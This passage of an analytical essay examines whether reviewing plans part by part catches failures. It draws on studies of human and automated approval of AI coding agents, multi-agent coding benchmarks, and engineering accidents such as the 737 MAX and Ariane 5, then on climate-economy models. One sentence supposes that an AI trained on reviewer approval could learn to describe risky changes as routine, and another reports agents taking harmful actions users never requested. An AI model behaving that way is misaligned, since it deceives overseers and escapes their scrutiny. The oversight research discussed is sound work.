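Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one permission prompt whose text had changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

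The testers had less at stake than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Its data from real use showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had mostly chosen their kind of approval, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

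These figures measure attention to single actions. They don't test coupling, because the planted command was dangerous whatever the agent did before or after it, and a tester needed to read only that line to refuse it. People who miss most such commands are unlikely to do better with a command that is harmful only in combination with one they approved an hour earlier.

Users seem to look harder at plans than at single actions. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Users may reject a plan because they wanted something else, so the higher rate isn't evidence that they find the flaws.

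Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight wears down the attention and skill it requires. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. A unit test checks one small piece of a program, so a developer who relies on unit tests alone is doing component review.

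### When people edit an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote a list of steps and then carried them out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise its execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

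Three of the six plans started with a perfect score of 5, and editing lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added steps (183) or split them (126). Deleting steps from a coupled plan is risky because a later step may need one that looks redundant, like the battery in the grid plan.

Editing clearly helped with one flawed plan, in which a single step contained two transactions and the agent left one out. The task never succeeded when people couldn't edit the plan, and it succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time when they could, even though splitting the step would have fixed the flaw.

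Most participants also trusted the flawed plans, which looked plausible. He et al. scored how well each person's trust matched the quality of the plan. The average score was between 0.75 and 0.97 out of 1 for the sound plans, depending on the task and the group, but between 0.03 and 0.27 for the flawed plans.

In another task, the plan was perfect, but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't fit the request. About 5% of attempts succeeded without supervision during execution, compared with about 22% when execution was supervised. Reviewing the written plan could not have caught this mistake, because the agent made it while carrying out the plan.

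The model in this study is now several generations old, and current agents write better plans. That could make review easier, because there are fewer flaws to find, or harder, because the remaining flaws look more plausible. He et al. didn't vary how much the steps depended on each other, so their results concern plan review in general.

### Do AI-written parts work together?

Software provides the most direct evidence on coupling, because researchers can run each part alone and then together. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) give an example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. One worker speeds up a price service by saving copies of recent prices, and changes the existing update function to clear outdated copies. Another worker adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without conflict. But the new function doesn't clear the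 saved copies, so the service may report a price of 100 after the database has changed it to 80.

An early test found that AI models were very bad at writing the conditions that prevent such failures. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used Dafny, a programming language in which each function can have a contract. A contract is a formal version of an interface condition, and a program checks that it holds. The researchers removed the contracts from 300 programs, each a chain of two to five functions, and asked 13 models to write them again.

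Models had passed more than 58% of earlier tests with single functions. On chains of functions, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 7% in up to eight tries. The final version of the study, by Xu and colleagues (2026), reports a best result of 2% on the chains. Often a model wrote a guarantee for one function that was slightly weaker than what the next function needed, and the proof then failed all the way down the chain.

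Coupling was one of several causes. The researchers had picked complicated functions, and the programs needed about three and a half times as many annotations as those in an earlier test. Feedback also made a large difference. When Claude Sonnet 4 created the test programs, it could work piece by piece and revise up to ten times when the checker found errors, and it produced a fully verified program in 47% of attempts. The same model passed only about 3% of the test when it had to write all the contracts without feedback.

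Newer models do much better at related work. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 proof tasks for systems written in Rust. That is a different test, so it doesn't show how much of the gap on Dafny chains has closed.

Other researchers compared one agent that handles two related tasks with two agents that handle one each:

- Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, asked agents to add two features to the same software. Paired agents could send each other messages.
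- Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, had two agents write different functions that shared the same data, with more or less detailed instructions.
- *Relic* (2026) includes a rerun of 47 CooperBench tasks with a newer model.
- Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents separate requests, without telling either agent about the other. Some pairs of requests needed incompatible edits to the same code, and others needed a shared interface.

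| Study | Model | One agent, both tasks | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues, January | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% |
| Chacón Sartori, March, full instructions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 58% |
| Chacón Sartori, March, minimal instructions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 25% |
| *Relic*, September | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% |
| Mediratta and colleagues, November, same code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |
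| Mediratta and colleagues, November, shared interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |

Two agents did worse in every row, but the rows don't show a trend over time because they use different measures. Chacón Sartori's figures are the share of tests passed, and the others are the share of task pairs completed.

Chacón Sartori made the problem harder on purpose by telling one agent to store data as lists and the other to store it as dictionaries, and by letting neither see the code that set up the shared data. The other studies also selected tasks that were likely to conflict.

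Mediratta and colleagues came closest to testing component review in a variation on the requests for incompatible edits. They let each agent run the real tests for its own request and fix whatever failed. The combined code still worked only 38% of the time. One agent with both requests and all the tests succeeded 98% of the time, so the requests were compatible and the model could satisfy them.

Many of these failures would at least be visible. When both halves passed their own tests but no combination worked, the standard merging tool reported a conflict 98% of the time. Failures over a shared interface were harder to notice. In 53% of them, the halves merged without a conflict but then failed because their names, function inputs or data formats didn't match. A reviewer who approved each half would have had no warning until the combined code ran.

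Telling the agents about each other only raised success on incompatible edits from 16% to 26%, which could be chance, and the best messaging system reached 32%. Success reached 54% when the second agent started from the first agent's finished code. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, a third agent that merged the two halves matched the single agent's 89% when it had the full instructions. Also giving it a list of the conflicts between the halves did not improve the result.

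### Have newer models closed the gap?

With Opus 4.8, the gap remained in November 2026 for agents working separately on tasks chosen to conflict. Mediratta and colleagues found the same pattern with three open-weight models, each run in two coding tools. Stronger models were already available, and the gap may be smaller for them.

Better organisation may matter as much as better models. *Relic* describes a system for organising teams of agents, with which paired Opus 4.6 agents completed 28 of the 47 tasks, up from 13. A single agent completed 26. With so few tasks, that difference means little, so the pair did about as well as the single agent.

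In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) let three commercial coding agents decide when to divide their work. With Claude Opus 5, having this option lowered the success rate from 83% to 59% on 100 short repair tasks, but raised it from 58% to 65% on 26 tasks that required building a whole code repository. Some failures were not caused by incompatible parts. In one 40-minute task, an agent running on Kimi K3 gave 22 commands to 20 helpers, waited for all of them to finish, and ran out of time before it could combine their work.

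Inconsistency is also a common problem when work spans several code repositories. In *CrossSWE* (2026), incompatible interfaces, protocols or files were the main cause of 44% of failures by a GPT model and 41% by a Claude model. Dependence between parts can make sound parts look like failures. According to *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), one broken element, such as a login page, prevented up to 14 later checks from running. Such cascades appeared in 39% of runs. A reviewer who counted failed checks would blame agents whose work might have been correct.

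None of these rates measures how often AI-written parts conflict in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues tested this by comparing two kinds of task. On tasks they built so that one change altered something the other relied on, GPT-5.5 produced a failure in 97% of 108 runs. On pairs of real changes from the history of Django, a widely used web framework, only one of 834 runs with AI-written code failed because the changes were combined. The real changes had already passed human review, which may have removed most conflicts before the study. The true rate for unreviewed work probably lies between these extremes, and it must depend heavily on how coupled the work is.

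### Can an AI reviewer read the whole plan?

An AI reviewer needs to divide a plan less than people do, because it can read every part of a long plan at once and knows something about power stations, heat pumps and contracts. This is the strongest reply to the worries above, and the coding experiments support it. A single agent that saw both requests did far better than two agents that each saw one. Ordinary programming mistakes caused 92% of the single agent's failures.

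More context also seems to help when reviewing single actions. Anthropic improved its automated check mainly by giving it more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of simulated attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Reading everything at once isn't always better than reviewing in parts. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) tests models that look for memory errors in programs, either by judging each program as a whole or by working through it in parts, using written summaries of what each part does. On 1,711 test cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught every error both ways, but working in parts reduced its false alarms from 153 to 96. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also raised fewer false alarms that way but missed 25 errors instead of 4. When working in parts, a Qwen model missed fewer errors but raised more than twice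 as many false alarms. The summaries act as interface conditions, so a summary that omits a condition can mislead every later judgement that relies on it.

A more basic objection is that the reviewer may share the author's mistakes. If the AI system that wrote the grid plan assumes that the battery's full 130 MW is firm capacity, a second copy reviewing all four proposals together will add up the megawatts correctly and find the same 10 MW surplus. Reviewing the whole plan can reveal interactions that nobody looked for, but not an assumption that the author and reviewer share.

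There is little evidence on how often this happens. Bowkis and colleagues infer the problem from shared weights and training data. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, lists correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents at once, but this is a general judgement and not a rate. The debate experiments give an indirect reason for concern, since critics helped only when they could assess answers better than the judge could, and a copy of the model that wrote the plan may not be able to do that.

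In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only 6 of those, or 5%. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that the check also caught, or 15%. If people and the check had made independent errors, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, so adding a person as a second reviewer would have helped less than the separate error rates suggest. Some commands probably looked less dangerous to both. Two copies of the same model have more in common than a person and a model do, so their errors may overlap more.

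A reviewer model from a different developer wouldn't share weights with the AI system that wrote the plan, but it would still share assumptions that both picked up from similar training data. Giving the reviewer information that didn't come from that system may help more. With the manufacturer's figures, for example, a reviewer can check how many hours the battery would last on a winter evening instead of having to take the plan's 130 MW as given.

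## What do engineering accidents show about parts that passed review?

In the coding experiments, researchers could run the combined program and see what broke. Makers of aircraft and spacecraft also divide work among teams and have specialists approve it, but they discover some conflicts between parts only after an accident. Official investigators then reconstruct what each reviewer knew, so these accidents provide detailed evidence of how approved parts can fail together.

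### A change to the Boeing 737

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, false sensor readings caused a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

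The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved the aircraft in March 2017. After the crashes, it asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the United States to examine the approval process. This group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on Boeing's internal emails.

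The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column resist less as they pulled back, but the rules require a smooth response. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

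Boeing originally intended MCAS only for high speeds and unusual manoeuvres, and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at those speeds. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in revision D and certified the aircraft with revision E. Its engineers saw no need to update the assessment because they considered high speed the critical case. Boeing did have pilots try the new version in a simulator, and they concluded that the hazard rating could stay the same.

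### One sensor and several alarms

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the angle is dangerously high, used only one of them on any flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian one. MCAS responded to the high readings as designed. When the pilots corrected the movement with switches on their control wheels and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight it acted more than 20 times.

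These sensors sit outside the aircraft, where birds and ground equipment can damage them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, but Boeing kept the design. An earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation.

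The FAA's method of reviewing modified aircraft made the problem easy to miss. The review covers whatever has changed and whatever the change affects. Boeing hadn't changed the sensors since the 737 NG, and MCAS didn't affect them, so they fell outside the review. But MCAS depended on the sensors, so a fault in one of them could now move the tail. A reviewer who applied the same rule to the power grid would check what closing the plant affects but not what the closure depends on.

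Boeing relied on pilots to deal with any unwanted stabiliser movement. It assumed they would need about one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move just over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing considered manageable. It could move the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support it. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took much longer to recognise and respond even to abnormal events they were expecting. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee's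 staff found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

The simulator tests also reproduced only one effect of a faulty sensor, the movement of the stabiliser. On a real flight, the same false reading would also shake the captain's control column as a stall warning and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the tests left out these warnings because Boeing wanted to measure how pilots responded to MCAS, whatever had triggered it. Boeing had checked that pilots could correct the stabiliser, but not that they could do so while working out which of several alarms mattered. On both accident flights, the crews didn't immediately carry out the procedure Boeing expected.

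Boeing did analyze combined failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered one worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Its engineers had already rated this case as catastrophic, so they didn't revise the analysis after adding MCAS. They therefore never examined how MCAS had changed the effects of a fault in one sensor, which is much more likely than a fault in both.

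Boeing also assumed that several MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would rebalance the aircraft after each. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

### Who saw the whole of MCAS?

The documents on MCAS were split between two main certification plans, one for the stabiliser and one for the autoflight computers. The FAA at first kept approval of the safety analysis in each plan. It then handed both approvals to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. By November 2016, it had already delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans in this way. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's certification organisation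 had about 1,500.

Boeing's employees also had a reason to make MCAS look minor. Notes from a 2013 meeting show they worried that emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser. Boeing has replied that it told the FAA about MCAS many times and called it new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but found that fragmented information had gone to disconnected groups, which made its implications hard to recognise.

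The same was true within Boeing. The chief project engineer who approved MCAS told the committee's staff that he hadn't known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the certification documents didn't evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Boeing had presented each change separately and shown that it met the relevant regulation, a process close to component review. The panel questioned whether the aircraft met some other requirements, such as those for stall tests, but it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for approving a modified aircraft.

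The crashes had causes besides component review. There were signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who did certification work for the FAA. Even a reviewer who combined every document the FAA received wouldn't have had the ten-second result. Boeing also got permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. It asked on the day its managers approved the more powerful version, and the FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

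Members of the panel recommended that the FAA assume any change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. They wanted the review to cover "areas affecting a change" as well as those the change affects. They also asked for mandatory reviews of the whole aircraft during certification, and for safety analyses that cover a complete function, including its unchanged parts. The panel didn't have to reach a consensus, so some of these proposals may not have had every member's support.

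Congress took up several of these ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. The act also required the FAA to revise its rules so that reviewers consider changes in the context of the whole aircraft. In 2024, the FAA updated its general requirements for system safety assessments, which the panel had criticised as out of date.

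Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The new version compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle rises too high. Pilots can now counter any stabiliser movement it makes with the control column alone.

### Three lost spacecraft

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs on the ground used different units. During the flight to Mars, the spacecraft often fired small thrusters to slow its spinning reaction wheels. One program calculated the effect of each firing in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45.

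This happened even though the two teams had a correct interface condition. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the interface document required metric units and that the navigators assumed the file complied. The file didn't comply, and no check on the ground software caught the error.

The error also interacted with the spacecraft's shape. The Orbiter's solar panels were asymmetrical, so sunlight turned it more and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The Orbiter was supposed to pass 226 km above the surface of Mars but passed at about 57 km, roughly 170 km too low. If the drift was roughly proportional to the number of firings, the expected number would have put it no more than about 17 km too low. It would probably have survived, because engineers thought it could do so at 80 km.

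The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had noticed discrepancies for months but reported them only informally. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said the real problem was that NASA's systems engineering and checks had failed to detect the mistake.

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed for a different reason on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had reused from the smaller Ariane 4. The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and orientation. One routine, which helped align this system before launch, had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4.

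The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never grew that large. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the conversion failed and the system shut down. A backup unit with identical software had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, which caused the rocket to break up.

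The assumption about horizontal speed was correct for the rocket it came from. Nobody tested it against Ariane 5's trajectory, because the engineers had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. They simulated whole flights with a software model in place of the real unit, partly because the unit had already passed its own tests. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that adequate tests of the unit or of the complete flight control system could have revealed the fault. Simulations after the accident reproduced it.

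Mars Polar Lander is a clear example of a failure in which the parts worked as designed. NASA lost contact with it on 3 December 1999 as it began its descent. The lander sent no data on the way down, so investigators could identify only a probable cause, an engine shutdown about 40 metres above the ground.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the surface. When the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal a landing, and the software stored that signal. At about 40 metres, when the software began acting on the sensors, it found the stored signal and turned off the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4.

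Neither the legs nor the software had malfunctioned. The false signal was an ordinary effect of unfolding the legs, and the software followed its written requirements, which didn't mention such signals. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) blamed inadequate software design and inadequate testing of the whole system. NASA's contractor had tested the complete lander, but the sensors were miswired because of a design error, so no false signal appeared. The engineers corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test.

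### Can reliable parts make a system safe?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that nobody can infer it from the reliability of the components. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety depends on how the components work together in a particular setting. In one of her examples, an engineer can say how reliably a valve opens, but can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing what it does in the plant.

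Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander support this claim most directly. Making their parts more reliable wouldn't have helped, because the parts were already following their specifications. A backup unit didn't help Ariane 5 either, since both units ran the same software under the same conditions.

The other two accidents involved faulty parts. A sensor on each 737 gave false readings, and the Orbiter's thruster file broke a written requirement. Better parts would have prevented those particular losses, but a more reliable sensor would only have made the dangerous combination on the 737 rarer, because MCAS would still have pushed the nose down in response to any false reading.

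Component tests are still useful if Leveson's claim is right. Engineers can use what they know about the parts to draw conclusions about the whole, but only if they have also verified how the parts connect. The Orbiter's teams had written down the right interface condition, but nobody had verified that the file met it.

### The designs that didn't fail

One objection is that these cases are famous because they failed. Engineers also divided up the design of thousands of aircraft that flew safely and so prompted no inquiry. In its covering letter, the Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years. The FAA's certification process, which the panel criticised heavily, had played a major part in that record.

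Engineers on every large project ask many questions like the Boeing engineer's about a single sensor, and most of the answers turn out to be right. That question looks prophetic in hindsight, but an investigator who reads only the emails from a failed project can't tell how unusual its warnings were.

The objection is correct about frequency, because four accidents can show what component review misses but not how often. Estimating that would require a sample of designs reviewed in parts, including the successful ones. The study of paired Django changes, which found almost no failures from combining them, used something closer to such a sample.

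However, aircraft makers do much more than review components. They test systems together on the ground, fly complete prototypes for months and monitor the fleet in service. Test flights of the whole 737 MAX exposed its poor handling at low speed. Aviation's safety record therefore supports dividing up the work and then testing how the parts fit together, but it isn't evidence that component review alone is enough.

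Integration tests also have limits. Boeing says that FAA staff observed the more powerful MCAS during certification flights, but with a working sensor, nothing would have made it activate wrongly. A test of the whole aircraft could have revealed the danger only if somebody had thought to feed MCAS a false reading and let all the alarms sound.

It is also hard to say how much reviewing in parts contributed to each loss. The assessment team judged that NASA had underfunded the 1998 Mars missions by about 30%, and with more money the teams might have caught both errors without organising their reviews differently.

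### How far does the comparison with AI plans go?

Engineering accidents resemble failures in AI-generated plans most closely in how people lose track of what one part assumes about another. Boeing expanded MCAS after assessing it, and an AI agent can revise one step of a plan after a person has approved the steps that rely on it. Agents also reuse existing code and procedures, which may carry assumptions that were true only in their original setting, as the code reused on Ariane 5 did. A reviewer who checks only what is new in a plan could overlook an old component that the new part depends on, as the FAA's rules allowed reviewers to do with the 737's sensors.

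Boeing employees described MCAS in a way that would attract less scrutiny. An AI system trained on reviewers' approval may have a similar incentive and could learn to present risky changes as routine, though the accidents can't confirm this.

An AI reviewer might have done better than the FAA at reading both certification plans together and noticing that they described the same function. The 24 FAA engineers also had several other Boeing models to oversee and had little time to do this. The AI still wouldn't have known about the ten-second test.

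Where AI plans differ from these engineering cases, they are often in a worse position. Engineers had specifications, so investigators could identify a requirement that someone had broken or left out. The instructions for an AI-written plan may be a few sentences long, without specifying what each part must do for the others. Engineers also had simulators and test rigs, even if they used them badly.

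They also had repeated flights. On the flight just before the Lion Air crash, a different crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. According to the NTSB, the captain noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, switched off its electric motor, and flew on by adjusting it manually. A near miss gives an organisation a chance to find the problem before anyone is hurt, although this aircraft took off again with the fault. A plan to close a power plant is carried out only once, so there may be no earlier attempt to learn from.

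AI-written software is easier to test as a whole than an aircraft or a one-off plan. A team can run the combined program thousands of times, with deliberate faults, for much less than a test flight costs. The accidents are more relevant to plans that act on the physical world or on institutions, because the first full test of such a plan may come when it is carried out.

Mars Polar Lander may be the most useful comparison for such plans, because its builders had one attempt and no record of how it ended. To save money, they had left out the equipment for sending data during the descent. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team accepted that this decision made sense for a single project but thought it indefensible for the Mars programme as a whole, because later missions needed to know what had gone wrong.

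## What do disputes over climate-economy models show?

After an accident, engineers can find out which parts conflicted and change the next design. Economists who advise on climate policy can't do the same, because a policy's results will take a century or more to appear and nobody can try another policy under the same conditions. They rely on integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy, emissions, climate and damages. Specialists in different fields supply the parts, and economists have argued for decades about whether to trust the combined model.

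Much of the argument concerns the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, in today's money. A policy passes a cost-benefit test if it prevents a tonne for less than this. The US government has used the figure to analyse more than 60 major regulations, according to *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022).

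### How DICE joins its parts

DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) is the most widely used of these models. William Nordhaus began developing it around 1990, and Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version. Most of the parameter values below come from an earlier draft, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023). DICE treats the world as one economy and moves forward in five-year steps. World output is

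*Q* = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) *A* *K*<sup>0.3</sup> *L*<sup>0.7</sup>

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is productivity. Ω is the share of output lost to climate damage, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions are

*E* = (σ*Y* + *E*<sub>land</sub>)(1 − μ)

Here *Y* is output before those two deductions, σ is emissions per unit of output, *E*<sub>land</sub> is emissions from land use, and μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents. Λ is proportional to μ<sup>2.6</sup>, so each further cut costs more than the last. At 2020 costs, preventing half of all emissions would take 1.8% of output, and preventing all of them would take 10.9%.

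Carbon dioxide builds up in the air and traps heat. In watts per square metre, the extra heat is

*F* = 3.93 log<sub>2</sub>(*M*/*M*<sub>1765</sub>) + the effect of other gases

where *M* is the amount of carbon in the air. Each doubling eventually warms the surface by 3.0°C, and further equations delay the warming because the oceans heat up slowly. If *T* is the warming since 1765, the damage is

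Ω = 0.003467 *T*<sup>2</sup>

or 3.1% of output at 3°C.

Climate damage then reduces output, so people invest less, and later generations have less capital, produce less and emit less. The climate equations contain another feedback loop. As past emissions and warming increase, land and oceans absorb a smaller share of new emissions, so more of each tonne stays in the air.

Discounting turns future losses into today's money. In its basic form, the discount rate is *r* = ρ + η*g*, where ρ is how much less people's well-being counts for each year further in the future, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as $20 today at a discount rate of 4% a year, and as $138 at 2%.

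A computer searches for the combination of emission cuts and saving that maximizes total discounted well-being. On the resulting path, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $50 a tonne, and the world warms by 2.6°C by 2100.

### Two changes to one carbon price

Barrage and Nordhaus attach a "warning label" to their damage curve. They fitted it to estimates for warming of 1 to 4°C, and the evidence beyond that is very limited. The economist Martin Weitzman thought the DICE curve implausibly low at high temperatures. As *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes, he suggested adding a term with a high exponent, so that 6°C of warming destroys half of output. One curve of this kind is

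Ω = 0.003467 *T*<sup>2</sup> + 0.375 (*T*/6)<sup>7</sup>

At 2°C the two curves are almost identical, and at 3°C they give losses of 3.1% and 3.4%. Economists could hardly distinguish them using evidence from the range of warming they have studied.

The discount rate is just as open to dispute. DICE starts at 4.5% a year and declines, while Rennert and colleagues prefer 2%.

A simplified calculation shows how the two choices interact. Suppose the world is 3°C warmer for the next hundred years and 6°C warmer for the hundred years after that. Output starts at $135 trillion a year and grows by 1% a year. One tonne of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 trillionths of a degree, so in the first year it does $60.75 of harm multiplied by the slope of the damage curve. The slopes at 3°C and 6°C are 0.021 and 0.042 on the DICE curve, and 0.028 and 0.479 on the steeper one. Adding up the discounted harm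 gives these carbon prices:

| Damage curve | Discount rate | Harm in the first century | Harm in the second century | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 4% | $40 | $4 | $44 |
| Steeper | 4% | $53 | $46 | $99 |
| DICE | 2% | $80 | $59 | $139 |
| Steeper | 2% | $106 | $677 | $783 |

The steeper curve alone adds $55 and the lower discount rate alone adds $95, but together they add $739. The interaction accounts for $589 of that, almost four times the two separate effects combined. Most of the extra damage from the steeper curve comes in the second century, which a 4% discount rate almost removes from the sum. If a damage specialist and a discounting specialist each tested one change on a government project that prevents emissions at $300 a tonne, both would reject it, even though it passes easily when both changes are made.

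The calculation exaggerates the effect by holding the warming fixed. If governments charged $783 a tonne, the world would be unlikely to reach 6°C, and the price would fall. DICE includes this response. When Barrage and Nordhaus made the damage curve about three times as high, the price rose only by a factor of two and a half, from $50 to $124, because emissions then fall faster in the model. In a separate run, a constant discount rate of 2% raised the price from $50 to $176. They give no figure for both changes together.

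### Weak parts and an untested whole

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, considers such models close to useless for setting policy. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he objects most strongly to the damage curve, which he says modellers invented without theory or data and could as easily have based on the cube of the temperature as on its square. Studies of past weather cover small changes over short periods, so they can't show what happens in the decades after a 5°C rise.

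Some modellers respond by assigning probability distributions to the uncertain numbers and running the model many times. Pindyck replies that nobody knows the right probabilities either. In earlier work, he found that three plausible distributions of future warming with the same mean and variance implied very different amounts that people should pay to prevent it.

He also objects to the combined model. He writes that its equations are hard to judge one at a time and even harder to understand as a system, and that policymakers may therefore trust the output because it comes from a computer.

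These objections call for different remedies. Better evidence could resolve the complaint about the damage curve, and that evidence would be just as necessary if the model's parts had no effect on each other. But even if every equation matched the best evidence in its field, the model could still leave out a link between two of them. Someone has to compare the whole model's results with real-world observations to find that omission.

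Barrage and Nordhaus offer a limited comparison of this kind. The 1992 version of DICE projected 399 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2015 and warming of 1.17°C, close to the 402 parts per million and 1.15°C in the current version. Yet it projected industrial emissions 16% too high and world output at about a third of the later figure. Barrage and Nordhaus call the record on output "a complete disaster", although much of the gap comes from a change in how they convert currencies. The match on temperature is therefore weak evidence that the parts were right. It also doesn't test the damage curve at 3°C, because the world hasn't warmed that much.

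Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor think that better damage curves wouldn't rescue the approach. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, sort their criticisms into three groups:

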